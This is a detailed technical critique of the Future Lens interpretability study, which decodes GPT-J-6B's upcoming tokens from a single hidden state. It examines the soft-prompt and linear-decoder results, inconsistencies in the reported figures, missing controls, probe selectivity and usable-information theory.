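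On the project's web page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) conclude from the example that the model has selected the whole title by the time it processes "from". The grid partly supports this, but the complete title appears in only one of the 28 cells in that column. The title is also a famous phrase, so once the target run has produced "Back", the model's weights may supply much of the rest. Bau suggested something similar in the interview. He imagines that the hidden state contains a compact pointer to the title and that the soft prompt triggers a lookup in the weights, which then supply the full wording.

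### How the display differs from the training setup

Training uses teacher forcing, whereas the display generates freely, adding each decoded token to the input before predicting the next. For example, the layer 17 cell reads "movie Back to the", although the source run continues with "Back". If the display had appended the source run's tokens, the target run would have had to predict "Back" right after receiving "Back", and "to" after "Back to". The sequence makes sense only if the target run received its own "movie" first.

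Free generation lets users decode a state without supplying the correct continuation, but errors can build up because a wrong first token changes the input for the other three. The tests avoid this by supplying the correct earlier tokens, so the paper's accuracies do not give the probability that all four tokens in a cell are correct.

An early mistake does not always make the later tokens wrong. At the token "y", two cells read "GreenbergDonough,". "Donough" is a strange continuation of "Greenberg", but it fits after "Mc", and two other cells in the column read "McDonough,". (Pal and colleagues give the surname as Donough, but McDonough seems more likely.) The hidden state seems to make "Donough" likely as the later part of the name even when the target run gets the first part wrong.

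The experiments use a different soft prompt for each layer, but Pal said in the interview that the tool's display uses a single prompt for every cell. This prompt comes from the layer that worked best, which was layer 14 in the tests at $N=1$. The other 27 rows therefore use a prompt trained on hidden states from a different layer. Some of the differences between rows may come from this mismatch, so the display is less reliable than a grid with 28 separately trained prompts for finding the layer where information first appears.

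## The learned prompt against linear decoders in GPT-J-6B

Pal and colleagues compared the soft prompt with two types of linear decoder, which do not use the frozen layers above the transplant. At $N=1$, the offset of "York" in the running example, the soft prompt's top token matched GPT-J-6B's own in 48.4% of test cases, compared with 29.2% for the better linear decoder.

### Two linear decoders

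The vocabulary decoder goes straight from the hidden state to a score for every vocabulary entry:

$$\hat y_{T+N}=\mathrm{softmax}(B\,h_T^l)$$

The matrix $B$ has 50,400 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 206 million weights. Each row holds the weights for one vocabulary entry, whose score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state. In effect, training gives the model a second output head, which predicts "York" from the hidden state at "in", where the original head predicts "New".

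The hidden-state decoder predicts another hidden state instead of a token:

$$\hat h_{T+N}^{28}=A\,h_T^l$$

The matrix $A$ is much smaller, with about 16.8 million weights. For $N=1$, it maps the state at "in" after layer $l$ to a prediction of the state that the model will have at "New" after layer 28. GPT-J-6B's own output head (the final normalization and the unembedding matrix) then turns this prediction into a distribution over tokens, in which "York" should have the highest probability.

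Apart from the normalization, the hidden-state decoder is a special case of the vocabulary decoder, because multiplying by $A$ and then by the unembedding matrix is the same as multiplying by one larger matrix. The vocabulary decoder could therefore in principle do almost anything the hidden-state decoder does, but it has to learn all 50,400 vocabulary entries from scratch, while the hidden-state decoder uses an output head that is already trained on them.

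Both decoders can only add up contributions from the individual numbers in the hidden state, and they can't look anything up in the model's weights. They can therefore find "York" only if the state contains it in a fairly direct form.

Pal and colleagues trained 112 decoders of each type, one for each combination of the 28 layers and four offsets. The vocabulary decoders together have 23.1 billion weights, almost four times as many as GPT-J-6B.

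### Training and test data

All the text comes from the Pile. Each training example is one token position and the text before it, which averages 518 tokens. Pal and colleagues trained the linear decoders on 100,000 such positions and the soft prompts on 10,000 of these, then drew another 1,000 for testing.

GPT-J-6B predicted the next token correctly at all of these positions. The condition applies only to that token, so the model's later predictions may differ from the document.

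Pal and colleagues introduced this filter to simplify the analysis, but it also makes the sample more predictable than ordinary text. When GPT-J-6B gets the next token wrong, its hidden state may well contain less information about the tokens after it, so the accuracies could be lower on unfiltered text. The model may also have memorized some of the test passages during training. Pal told The Cognitive Revolution that the project grew out of her interest in memorized text such as licence codes, where a few tokens are enough for a model to produce the next ten or twenty. The published results don't separate memorized passages from others.

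At $N=1$, 64.3% of the tokens to predict have fewer than four characters and 17.3% are punctuation marks, so many correct readings will be commas, short words or pieces of words rather than names like "York".

### Accuracy at each offset

The table gives the best Precision@1 of each method, in percent.

| Method | N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
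| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear decoder to hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear decoder to vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

The printed table has four columns of numbers but only three headings, and the column without a heading is $N=0$. Each number comes from the layer where the method did best, so the numbers in one column can belong to different layers. Bau said in the interview that the team reported the best fixed prompt they had found. With 1,000 test tokens, sampling error is about three percentage points either way for accuracies near 50%. The soft prompt's lead at $N=1$ is far too large to be due to sampling error, but the difference between the two linear decoders at that offset could be.

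Pal described the $N=0$ column as a sanity check. With a transplant after layer 28, any prompt should in theory score 100%, but the soft and fixed prompts both score only 97.0%. The missing three points could come from rounding or from a layer count that is off by one, which would leave one layer of the target run to alter the result.

The vocabulary decoder's 85.7% is below what a linear decoder can reach. GPT-J-6B's own output head is very nearly a linear map, so some matrix $B$ must get almost every token right from the last layer. Training didn't find it, probably because 100,000 examples are only about two per vocabulary entry. The decoder's scores at later offsets may be too low for the same reason.

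From $N=1$ to $N=3$, the linear decoders lose about half their accuracy, the fixed prompt gains almost 16 points, and the soft prompt stays roughly level. Pal attributes the fixed prompt's gain to the correct earlier tokens that the target run receives, one at $N=1$ and three at $N=3$. The linear decoders receive none, so their task gets harder with distance, while the prompts' task may get easier.

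Pal and colleagues say their main results come from training for $N=1$. This can't be true of the linear decoders at $N=0$, because a decoder trained to answer "York" would not answer "New" as often as 98% of the time. The linear decoders' scores at $N=2$ and $N=3$ presumably also come from decoders trained for those offsets.

### The average lead

Pal and colleagues summarize the comparison by stating that the soft prompt's Precision@1 is on average "24.8% higher" than that of the best baseline method. The leads in percentage points, calculated from the accuracy table, are as follows:

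| Lead of the soft prompt over | N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 | Mean of N=1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 0.0 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 17.2 |
| Linear decoder to hidden state | −1.0 | 19.2 | 24.7 | 31.1 | 25.0 |
| Linear decoder to vocabulary | 11.3 | 20.9 | 24.3 | 32.2 | 25.8 |
| Better linear decoder | −1.0 | 19.2 | 24.3 | 31.1 | 24.9 |
| Best rival of any kind | −1.0 | 19.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 14.4 |

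The mean lead over the best rival is 14.4 points, well short of the published 24.8. The mean lead over the better linear decoder is 24.9, and rounding could explain the difference. So "baseline" in the published average probably means only the linear decoders, and "24.8%" probably means percentage points. (In relative terms, 48.4% is 66% higher than 29.2%.) The table doesn't rule out that the published figure is instead an average over all 28 layers.

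The soft prompt's lead over the linear decoders grows with the offset, but its lead over the fixed prompt shrinks from 27.6 points to 10.4. At $N=3$, the fixed prompt, an ordinary sentence with no training, reaches more than three quarters of the soft prompt's accuracy.

The learned prompt's published average leads on the looser measures, Precision@5 and Precision@10, are 25.3% and 25.1%. The lead should have shrunk on these measures if the linear decoders' mistakes had mostly been near misses, but it stayed the same.

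### Surprisal

The table gives each method's best surprisal, for which lower values are better.

| Method | N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 0.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Linear decoder to hidden state | 0.8 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Linear decoder to vocabulary | 0.9 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 14.2 |

If the logarithms are natural, a surprisal of 4.5 corresponds to a probability of one in 90, 8.8 to one in 6,600, and 14.1 to one in 1.3 million. At $N=1$ the fixed prompt is less accurate than either linear decoder, but its surprisal is much lower, so its wrong answers must be more plausible than theirs.

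The two tables together let us estimate how bad the linear decoders' mistakes are. At its best layer, the hidden-state decoder is right in 29.2% of cases and has an average surprisal of at least 14.1. If its surprisal averages 1 when it is right, it must average at least 19.5 when it is wrong, which corresponds to assigning the correct token a probability of about one in 300 million. The same calculation for the soft prompt gives 7.8, or about one in 2,400.

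The missing earlier tokens probably explain part of this difference. Suppose the token at $N=0$ is a fragment such as "Mc". Without this fragment, a decoder may predict "the" next, which is almost impossible after "Mc". The target run can avoid this mistake because its input includes "Mc". Still, one in 300 million seems very low for a trained decoder's average mistake, and Pal and colleagues don't give examples that would help explain it.

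### The bigram baseline

Any of these methods could get some answers right just by exploiting common word pairs. To measure this effect, Pal and colleagues built a bigram model from 900,000 documents in the Pile. Given a token, the model predicts the one that most often followed it in those documents. It reached 20.1% on the test data at $N=1$.

Pal and colleagues don't specify which token the bigram model starts from, but Pal's remarks in the interview suggest that it predicts "York" from "New". She said that $N=2$ and $N=3$ would have required trigram and four-gram models, which were too large for the team to compute. Those models use two and three preceding tokens, which matches the number of tokens appended at each offset.

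The soft prompt's accuracy at $N=1$ is 2.4 times the baseline. The hidden-state decoder is 9.1 points above the baseline and the vocabulary decoder is 7.4 points above it, although neither receives "New". By this standard, the linear decoders recover some information about later tokens from the hidden state, but much less than the soft prompt produces.

The fixed prompt scored only 0.7 points above the baseline, a difference of seven test tokens, so it did about as well as a table of word pairs. This puzzled the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, who had expected a natural-language prompt to work. Bau replied that most interventions in a model's hidden states simply disrupt it, and compared this one to brain damage. He added that there might be a better prompt that the team hadn't found.

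There is no baseline for $N=2$ and $N=3$. A trigram or four-gram model would use more context and could score higher than the bigram model's 20.1%, so that figure isn't a fair baseline for the soft prompt's 43.7% and 46.9%.

### The peak at layer 14

At $N=1$, the soft prompt is most accurate when the hidden state comes from layer 14, the middle of the model. Pal and colleagues infer that the middle layers encode information about later tokens. Bau suggested in the interview that the later layers erase some of this information and use the space for something else.

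The decline after layer 14 may also occur because a later transplant leaves the appended token fewer layers in which to use the vector. Accuracy could therefore fall even if the hidden states kept all their information about "York".

The linear decoders help distinguish these explanations because they don't depend on the layers above. If the later layers erased the information, the linear decoders should also get worse there. In the interview, Labenz describes their curves as fairly flat with a slight climb, and Pal and colleagues mention that the hidden-state decoder has a small advantage over the vocabulary decoder in the last layers. The paper's breakdown by token type also implies accuracies of 24.7% and 25.4% for the two linear decoders at layer 14, below their best scores of 29.2% and 27.5% in other layers. So the soft prompt's decline is probably at least partly mechanical, though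 the later layers could still erase information that only the soft prompt can use.

The rise before layer 14 can't have the same cause, because a transplant into a lower layer leaves more layers to process the hidden state. The rise is therefore better evidence about the hidden states, and it suggests that they gain usable information about later tokens over the first half of the layers.

### Accuracy by confidence

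Pal and colleagues also sorted the soft prompt's predictions at $N=1$ into four groups by the model's confidence:

| Confidence | 0–30% | 30–60% | 60–90% | 90–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26% | 57% | 77% | 95% |

They call this confidence in the "next token prediction", which could refer to "New" in the source run or to the decoded "York" in the target run. The second reading better fits their advice to trust decoded tokens when the model is confident. If it is right, the confidence is well calibrated, since each group's accuracy falls within its confidence range. They report similar trends for $N=2$ and $N=3$.

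This is perhaps the most useful result for someone using the method as a tool, because it separates readings that are usually right from those that are usually wrong. Pal and colleagues don't report the group sizes, but if the groups cover the same test tokens, the overall accuracy of 48.4% means that at most a third of the predictions can be in the reliable top group and at least 28% must be in the bottom one.

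### Named entities and token types

Pal and colleagues measured accuracy separately on multi-token named entities to test whether the method mainly works on names, as the running example might suggest, since a model could store names as units. The soft prompt's accuracy on them was 44%, 42% and 37% for $N=1$, 2 and 3, compared with 48.4%, 43.7% and 46.9% overall. They call this "similar or slightly lower" and conclude that information about later tokens is widespread. The difference at $N=3$ is almost ten points, which is more than slight, but lower accuracy on names goes against the idea that names drive the results. Perhaps the difference is larger there because many names have already ended by the fourth token. Pal and colleagues don't report how many test cases contained names.

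Pal and colleagues also broke down the accuracy at $N=1$ by the type of the last token in the source text. In the running example, that token is "in". All four methods use hidden states from layer 14 here. The counts follow from a separate table of how often each type occurs among the 1,000 test tokens.

| Last source token | Test tokens | Linear to vocabulary | Linear to hidden state | Fixed prompt | Soft prompt |
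|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, no space before it | 120 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 | 32.5 |
| Lowercase, space before it | 420 | 26.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 51.9 |
| Uppercase, no space before it | 24 | 29.2 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| Uppercase, space before it | 19 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 10.5 | 31.6 |
| Under four characters | 578 | 26.5 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 46.9 |
| Four characters or more | 422 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 18.0 | 52.1 |
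| Punctuation | 157 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 16.6 | 47.8 |
| Numerical | 24 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 33.3 |

In Pal and colleagues' table, the soft prompt scores 23.3% on uppercase tokens without a space, such as "V" or "TABLE", while the linear decoders score 29.2% and 26.3%. This contradicts their statement that the soft prompt beats the linear model for every type of token.

The row contains only 24 tokens, so each token is worth 4.2 points and the soft prompt trails the vocabulary decoder by one or two tokens. Some of the row's numbers must also be wrong, because 24 tokens can't produce 23.3% or 26.3%. The possible values in this range are 20.8%, 25.0%, 29.2% and 33.3%. If 23.3 is a misprint for 33.3, the soft prompt got eight tokens right and the claim holds. The 26.3 could have been copied by mistake from the row below, where it is a possible value (five of 19). Both explanations are guesses,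 and the row is too small to support a conclusion either way.

The rows for token length, which together cover all 1,000 test tokens, have a smaller discrepancy. They imply 491 correct predictions for the soft prompt, or 49.1%, but its best result at any layer is supposed to be 48.4%. The breakdown may come from a slightly different run.

The soft prompt's advantage is largest after longer tokens and after lowercase tokens that follow a space. Pal and colleagues suggest that information about how to complete long words is hard for a linear decoder to access, while the soft prompt can reach it through the model's own weights. Their examples of these token types make this doubtful, because " sense", " tests" and " punitive" are complete words, usually followed by a new word. After tokens from the middle or end of a word, such as "itability" and "ension", the soft prompt reaches only 32.5% and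 leads the better linear decoder by 7.3 points.

Almost a quarter of the test tokens fit none of the six types based on case, punctuation or digits. The published data don't show what these tokens are, but they probably include capitalized words such as "New", line breaks and indentation. If the six types don't overlap, the soft prompt's accuracy on the remaining tokens is just under 60%, higher than in any row of the table. The Pile contains computer code, whose repetitive layout could be one reason for the high accuracy.

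### Limitations and later work

Pal and colleagues list several limitations. They ran the experiments only on GPT-J-6B and mostly on English text, and their 100,000 training samples are few compared with the model's own training data. They had no earlier method to compare with because nobody had specifically tried to decode distant tokens from a single hidden state. They name recurrent networks and non-autoregressive generators, which produce several tokens at once, as decoders still to be tested. They also stopped at four tokens, so it is unknown how far ahead a single state can be read.

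No replication of the soft-prompt experiment on another model seems to have appeared by October 2026. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Labenz guessed that larger models might give better results because their middle layers represent meaning more clearly. Pal leaned the same way and expected the middle layers to remain important. Bau was more cautious and called this "a gap in our knowledge" that needed more experiments.

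The linear decoders have had more successors. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* uses a version of the hidden-state decoder whose matrix must be orthogonal. Such a matrix can rotate or mirror a vector but can't stretch it or discard any part. Its inverse is its transpose, so researchers can also calculate backward from a future state to the earlier state that would lead to it.

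*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes with the same design as the vocabulary decoder, plus a bias term, to predict the model's own later tokens on text from the Pile. Its results are not directly comparable with those for GPT-J-6B because it reports top-5 accuracy and compares the probes with a unigram model, which uses only token frequencies and is easier to beat than the bigram model.

*LightMTP* (2026) applies linear decoders to the last hidden states of several models to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead. It trains the decoders on 80% of up to two million positions for each distance, which gives it up to 16 times as many training positions as Pal and colleagues had. Some of the models were trained to predict only the next token, as GPT-J-6B was, and others to predict several upcoming tokens at once. The decoders recovered future tokens more accurately from all the models trained to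 predict several tokens, though they were often less accurate on the immediate next token. How much a linear decoder can read from a hidden state therefore depends on how the model was trained, and the low linear scores for GPT-J-6B may not carry over to models with a different training objective.

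## How much of the accuracy comes from the hidden state

When the target run outputs "York", the hidden state from "in" is only one possible reason. The target run also receives the appended token "New", which "York" often follows. GPT-J-6B's frozen weights contain facts about New York, including the location of Madison Square Garden. Training may also have biased the soft prompt, for example toward continuations that are common in the Pile. The soft prompt's 48.4% accuracy at $N=1$ combines these influences, and Pal and colleagues ran few of the comparisons that would separate them.

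### The appended tokens

With teacher forcing (equations 9 and 11), the target run receives the source run's earlier tokens, while a linear decoder gets only the hidden state. At $N=3$, for example, the linear decoder has to predict the token after "City" without receiving "City" as input. This makes the comparison unfair to the linear decoder, and more so as the offset grows.

On the project's web page, Pal and colleagues describe their decoding as "based only on the information within that single hidden state". This description fits the display, which appends the target run's own output, better than it fits the accuracy figures, which depend on tokens from the source run.

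This fits the trends across offsets, where the linear decoders become less accurate as the offset grows and the fixed prompt becomes more accurate. The fixed prompt uses the same kind of hidden state at every offset, and only the number of appended tokens increases.

The appended token could account for much of the soft prompt's lead at $N=1$. The better linear decoder is right in 29.2% of cases without the token, and the bigram table is right in 20.1% using only the token. If they were right in entirely different cases, and the correct answer were always chosen, combining them would give 49.3% accuracy, slightly more than the soft prompt. A real combination would score lower because their correct cases would overlap and the choice would sometimes be wrong. But using the state and the token together can also give correct predictions in cases where neither is enough alone, so this rough calculation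 can't show where the lead actually comes from.

### The no-state control

The most direct way to measure the state's contribution is to run the same prompt with the same appended tokens but without the source state:

$$\hat y^*_{M+N}=G(c+[x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+N}])$$

Pal and colleagues define this distribution in their equation 7 for $N=0$, with no appended tokens, but don't report its accuracy at any offset.

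*Conditional probing* (2021) provides a formal version of this control. A probe is a decoder that researchers train to test what information a representation contains. Let $B$ be the information that is available anyway (here the appended tokens) and $\phi(X)$ the representation (here the hidden state). One probe receives $B$ and $\phi(X)$. The other receives $B$ and a constant, such as a vector of zeros, in place of $\phi(X)$. The difference in their performance estimates

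$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,\phi(X))$$

Here $Y$ is the token to predict, and $\mathcal V$ is the set of decoders the researchers allow. $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average log loss that any of these decoders can reach, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the decoder gives to the correct token. Both probes receive $B$, so repeating $B$ doesn't count toward the representation's contribution.

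Comparing the soft prompt's 48.4% accuracy with the bigram table's 20.1% resembles conditional probing, because both decoders use the appended token and only the soft prompt also uses the hidden state. However, conditional probing requires both decoders to be of the same kind, and these two are not.

At $N=1$ this may not matter much. Without the state, the target run has only one token from the source run, and the guesses from a table built from 900,000 documents should be nearly as good as one token allows. A no-state soft prompt could do somewhat better by adapting to the test data, which contains only positions where GPT-J-6B predicted the next token correctly. This seems unlikely to make up 28 points, so the state probably contributes a large part of the accuracy at $N=1$. There is no comparable baseline for $N=2$ and $N=3$, where the appended tokens give the target run more information.

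*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes dividing the conditional gain by the available headroom. The floor is what the observed information $O$ already determines about the target, the ceiling is what the full input determines, and the headroom is the distance between them. For continuous targets, with $R^2$ as the share of variance that a probe explains, the measure is

$$U_{H|O}=\frac{R^2_{[O;H]}-R^2_O}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

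where $H$ is the representation. The same idea can be applied loosely to the accuracies in Future Lens. The ceiling is 100%, because the full source text determines the model's greedy continuation. With the bigram table as the floor, the soft prompt covers

$$\frac{48.4-20.1}{100-20.1}\approx 35\%$$

of the headroom at $N=1$. At $N=3$, the fixed prompt's 36.5% can serve as a makeshift floor, which gives about 16%. This is a poor substitute for a real control, because the fixed prompt also received the state, which may have helped or disrupted it. Training could also raise a no-state prompt above the fixed prompt's accuracy. Still, the estimate suggests that the state's contribution at $N=3$ could be much smaller than the soft prompt's 46.9% implies.

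### A transplant after layer 28

For later tokens, a transplant after layer 28 is close to a no-state control. Under the paper's numbering, no layer follows layer 28, so later positions can't use the transplanted vector. At $N=1$, the layer-28 soft prompt has the same task, appended tokens and targets as the other 27, but no usable state.

The published experiment therefore already includes a close equivalent of the missing control. Pal and colleagues plot each method's accuracy against the layer of the hidden state, with a separate panel for each offset. At $N=1$, the state's contribution is the soft prompt's peak accuracy minus its accuracy at the right-hand end of the curve. They give numbers only for each method's best layer and for layer 14, and they compare the peak with the bigram line instead of this end point. The same comparison works for the fixed prompt at all later offsets. It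 is less exact for the soft prompt at $N=2$ and $N=3$, because it was trained with only one appended token.

This depends on the layer count, which is uncertain. If the code left one layer above the top transplant, some information from the state could still reach later positions.

In the "from" column of the "Marty McFly from" grid, the layer-28 cell reads "Back", "future", a full stop and a line break. "Back" is correct because the transplanted state predicts it directly, but the target run then produces "future" instead of "to". The layer-25 cell reads "Back to the Future". So the prompt and the word "Back" were not enough to produce even such a famous title, and the state must have contributed to the correct reading at layer 25. The layer-27 cell reads "the movie" followed by an opening quotation mark and "Back", which suggests that even one remaining layer can transfer some information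 about the film.

The bottom row also shows how the prompt tends to continue on its own. In the "y" column, the layer-28 cell reads "Mc and I'm", and so do the cells for layers 24, 25 and 26. Everything after "Mc" in those three cells is what the target run produces without a usable state, so it isn't evidence about what the state contains. The phrase "and the other", which appears in three of the five columns, may also come from the prompt. So could the "future" in "Back future", since the layer-28 cell in the "Fly" column ends in "and the future". If one layer did remain, though, both instances of "future" could come from the film.

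The bottom row of the display differs from the layer-28 point in the accuracy plot. The display uses one soft prompt for every cell, so this row shows a prompt that was trained with a state and then used without one. Such a prompt may do badly because it has learned to rely on the state. The layer-28 prompt in the accuracy tests never had a usable state at $N=1$, so it had to learn to predict as well as it could from the appended token. This makes it the better control, and it also matches the definition in *Conditional probing* more closely.

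### The middle-layer peak

The soft prompt's peak accuracy at layer 14 may likewise reflect both how much usable information the state contains and how many layers remain to process it.

A toy calculation shows that these two factors can produce a peak in the middle even if the model never erases anything. Suppose the usable information in the state grows in proportion to the layer number $l$ and is greatest at layer 28. Suppose also that the later positions' ability to use it is proportional to the number of remaining layers, $28-l$. The state's contribution is then proportional to

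$$l\,(28-l)$$

which is 147 at layer 7, 196 at layer 14, 147 again at layer 21, and 0 at layer 28. The peak falls exactly at layer 14 only because the example uses straight lines, but many other combinations of a rising and a falling factor would also peak somewhere in the middle.

The Marty McFly grid suggests that the number of remaining layers doesn't always matter much. The complete title appears at layer 25, with only three layers left. Perhaps a few layers are enough for a well-known phrase but not for less familiar text.

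An experiment could hold the number of reading layers constant. For example, the later positions could have access to the transplanted state for exactly seven layers after a transplant at each layer from 1 to 21. If accuracy still peaked in the middle, the number of remaining layers could not explain the peak. However, the seven layers would differ for each transplant, and some may be better at reading the state than others. Another option is to put states from different source layers into the same target layer, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues did for other tasks. The reading layers would then be the same in every test, but many states would arrive in a format that the target layer doesn't normally receive.

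### Few trained weights, many frozen ones

The method could be defended on the grounds that the soft prompt has far fewer trained parameters than even the smaller linear decoder, and so has little room to learn the task by itself. On this argument, its higher accuracy must come from the hidden state, and the frozen layers only bring out information that a linear decoder can't extract.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation. For example, a part-of-speech probe might memorize that "walk" is a verb. To detect this, they use control tasks. To build one, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes, researchers assign a random label to each word in the vocabulary, then relabel the whole text accordingly.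 Since the labels are random, the probe has to learn them itself. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, and a high value is a sign that the probe depends on information in the representation.

Training few weights doesn't guarantee high selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task with random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real labels. Other tests in the paper suggested that the probe was selective, so the paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for a random task, rather than concluding that the probe was unselective.

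*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that a control task is rather unlike the real task. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in real text it can be either. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorize words and ignore context.

Pal and colleagues ran no control task for Future Lens. Such a task could assign a random successor to every appended token, so that "piano" might have to follow "New", and train the soft prompt to produce these successors. The prompt would probably fail, because its ten vectors couldn't store random successors for thousands of tokens. But this failure would only limit how much the prompt itself could have learned. The prompt doesn't need to store that "York" often follows "New", because GPT-J-6B's frozen weights already contain this information. The number of trained weights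 therefore doesn't limit what the appended tokens and the frozen model contribute.

### An example with two features

The other half of the defence is that frozen layers can bring out information that a matrix can't. This is true in principle, as an invented example shows. Suppose some texts describe hot or cold weather, and the model continues each with two tokens. The four cases are equally common:

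| Weather | Token at N=0 | Token at N=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | "very" | "hot" |
| Hot | "not" | "cold" |
| Cold | "very" | "cold" |
| Cold | "not" | "hot" |

Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers, $s$ and $r$, where $s$ is $+1$ for hot weather and $-1$ for cold, and $r$ is $+1$ if the next token is "very" and $-1$ if it is "not". The token at $N=1$ is "hot" whenever $s$ and $r$ have the same sign.

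A linear decoder computes a score $w_1s+w_2r+b$ and answers "hot" if the score is positive. To get both "hot" cases right, it needs

$$w_1+w_2+b>0\quad\text{and}\quad -w_1-w_2+b>0$$

Adding these gives $b>0$. The two "cold" cases require

$$w_1-w_2+b<0\quad\text{and}\quad -w_1+w_2+b<0$$

which gives $b<0$. No linear decoder can therefore get all four cases right, and the best possible result is three. A single feed-forward block can solve the problem, because $|s+r|$ is 2 in the "hot" cases and 0 in the "cold" ones. The frozen layers could thus recover a token that the state fully determines but that a linear decoder can't read reliably.

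Now suppose the state contains only $s$. The soft prompt can still get all four cases right, because the appended "very" or "not" provides $r$, and $s$ and $r$ together determine the token at $N=1$. The state alone gives no information about that token, since "hot" and "cold" are equally likely in either kind of weather. The appended token alone gives no information about it either.

So the soft prompt can score perfectly whether the state determines the later token or, on its own, contains no information about it. The no-state control can't distinguish these two versions, because its accuracy is 50% in both. It measures how much the state adds to the appended tokens, which can be a lot even if the state doesn't determine the answer. Telling the two versions apart would require withholding the appended token as well, for example by training the soft prompt with an uninformative vector in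 its place.

The example also shows that a fair linear comparison takes some care. A separate linear decoder for each appended token would get all four cases right. Adding the appended token to the input of a single linear decoder would not help, because the decoder would still only add up $s$ and $r$.

### "Encoded" and "recoverable by this model"

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute. In their framework, the usable information that a hidden state $h$ contains about a token $Y$ is the amount by which receiving $h$ lowers the best log loss that an allowed decoder can reach:

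$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h)$$

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that usable information equals Shannon information when every possible function is allowed. Encryption shows how the two can differ. An encrypted text has the same Shannon information about its contents as the original, but a reader who can't decrypt it can't use that information. Decryption increases the usable information without adding anything new. In Xu and colleagues' terms, computation can create usable information, though it can't create Shannon information.

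In the first version of the weather example, the state contains one bit of Shannon information about the token at $N=1$. The usable information is also one bit if the decoders can include a feed-forward block, but it is zero for linear decoders, because the linear decoder with the lowest log loss gives "hot" and "cold" a probability of one half each. A linear decoder with a well-chosen threshold could still get three of the four cases right.

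Whether the state at "in" encodes "York" similarly depends on which decoders are allowed. If any function is allowed, the answer is almost automatically yes, as the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies. Linear decoders and the soft prompt give different accuracies, and neither measures the true amount of information in the state.

Pal and colleagues conclude that a single hidden state encodes information about outputs more than one token ahead. The soft prompt's accuracy more directly supports a weaker claim, that GPT-J-6B's remaining layers can recover the token at $N=1$ in almost half of cases from the state and the token before it. This is still interesting because the same layers process such states in ordinary use, so what they can recover is more relevant to the model's behaviour than what an unrelated network could extract. However, they recover the token with a prompt that was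 trained for the purpose and is absent from the source run, so the accuracy doesn't show whether GPT-J-6B uses the information in the same way without that prompt.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a pointwise version of usable information, which measures it for a single case and can be negative if the model does better by ignoring the input. For Future Lens, this would mean comparing the probability of "York" with and without the state. If the probability were 0.3 with the state and 0.1 without it, the state would contribute $\log_2 3\approx 1.6$ bits. The display could shade its cells by this difference instead of by confidence, so phrases such as "and I'm" would appear pale unless the state made them more likely.

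### Tests of verbalized activations

Similar doubts apply to methods that describe hidden states in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether two of these methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), convey information that one can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Both methods give hidden states to a second language model, the verbalizer, which answers questions about them. LIT trains the verbalizer to do this and gives it the states at all positions of a layer, while Patchscopes in these tests used a single state and no training. Li and colleagues regard Future Lens as covered by the Patchscopes approach, but did not test its soft prompt.

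The first test was a baseline that gave the verbalizer no hidden states, only the original text and a question, such as what currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline averaged 64% over six kinds of question, compared with 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 68%, 61% and 27%. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that the verbalizer found anything in the states beyond the input text.

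Li and colleagues also trained models to reconstruct the input text from hidden states, then asked a language model the same questions about the reconstructed text. When this method and Patchscopes both used a single layer-15 state, and Patchscopes inserted it into only one target layer, the answers based on reconstructed text were better in 22 of 24 comparisons. A single state can evidently contain enough of the input text for a language model to work out many answers itself.

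The clearest evidence that the verbalizer contributes its own knowledge comes from a test in which Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the source model, on facts about invented people. When the source model processed a person's name and the verbalizer received the resulting state, Patchscopes gave the correct answer in 24% to 50% of cases, depending on the attribute. These facts must have come from the verbalizer. When only the source model was trained on facts about a different set of invented people, both methods scored 0% on all six attributes.

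Future Lens uses the same weights for the source and target runs, so their knowledge can't differ in this way. A correct prediction therefore doesn't show whether the source run had already retrieved the city by that layer or the target run retrieved it afterwards.

A text-only baseline would also mean something different for Future Lens. Running GPT-J-6B on the source text reproduces the model's continuation perfectly, so no decoder of hidden states could do better. The method can instead show where in the computation information about future tokens becomes available.

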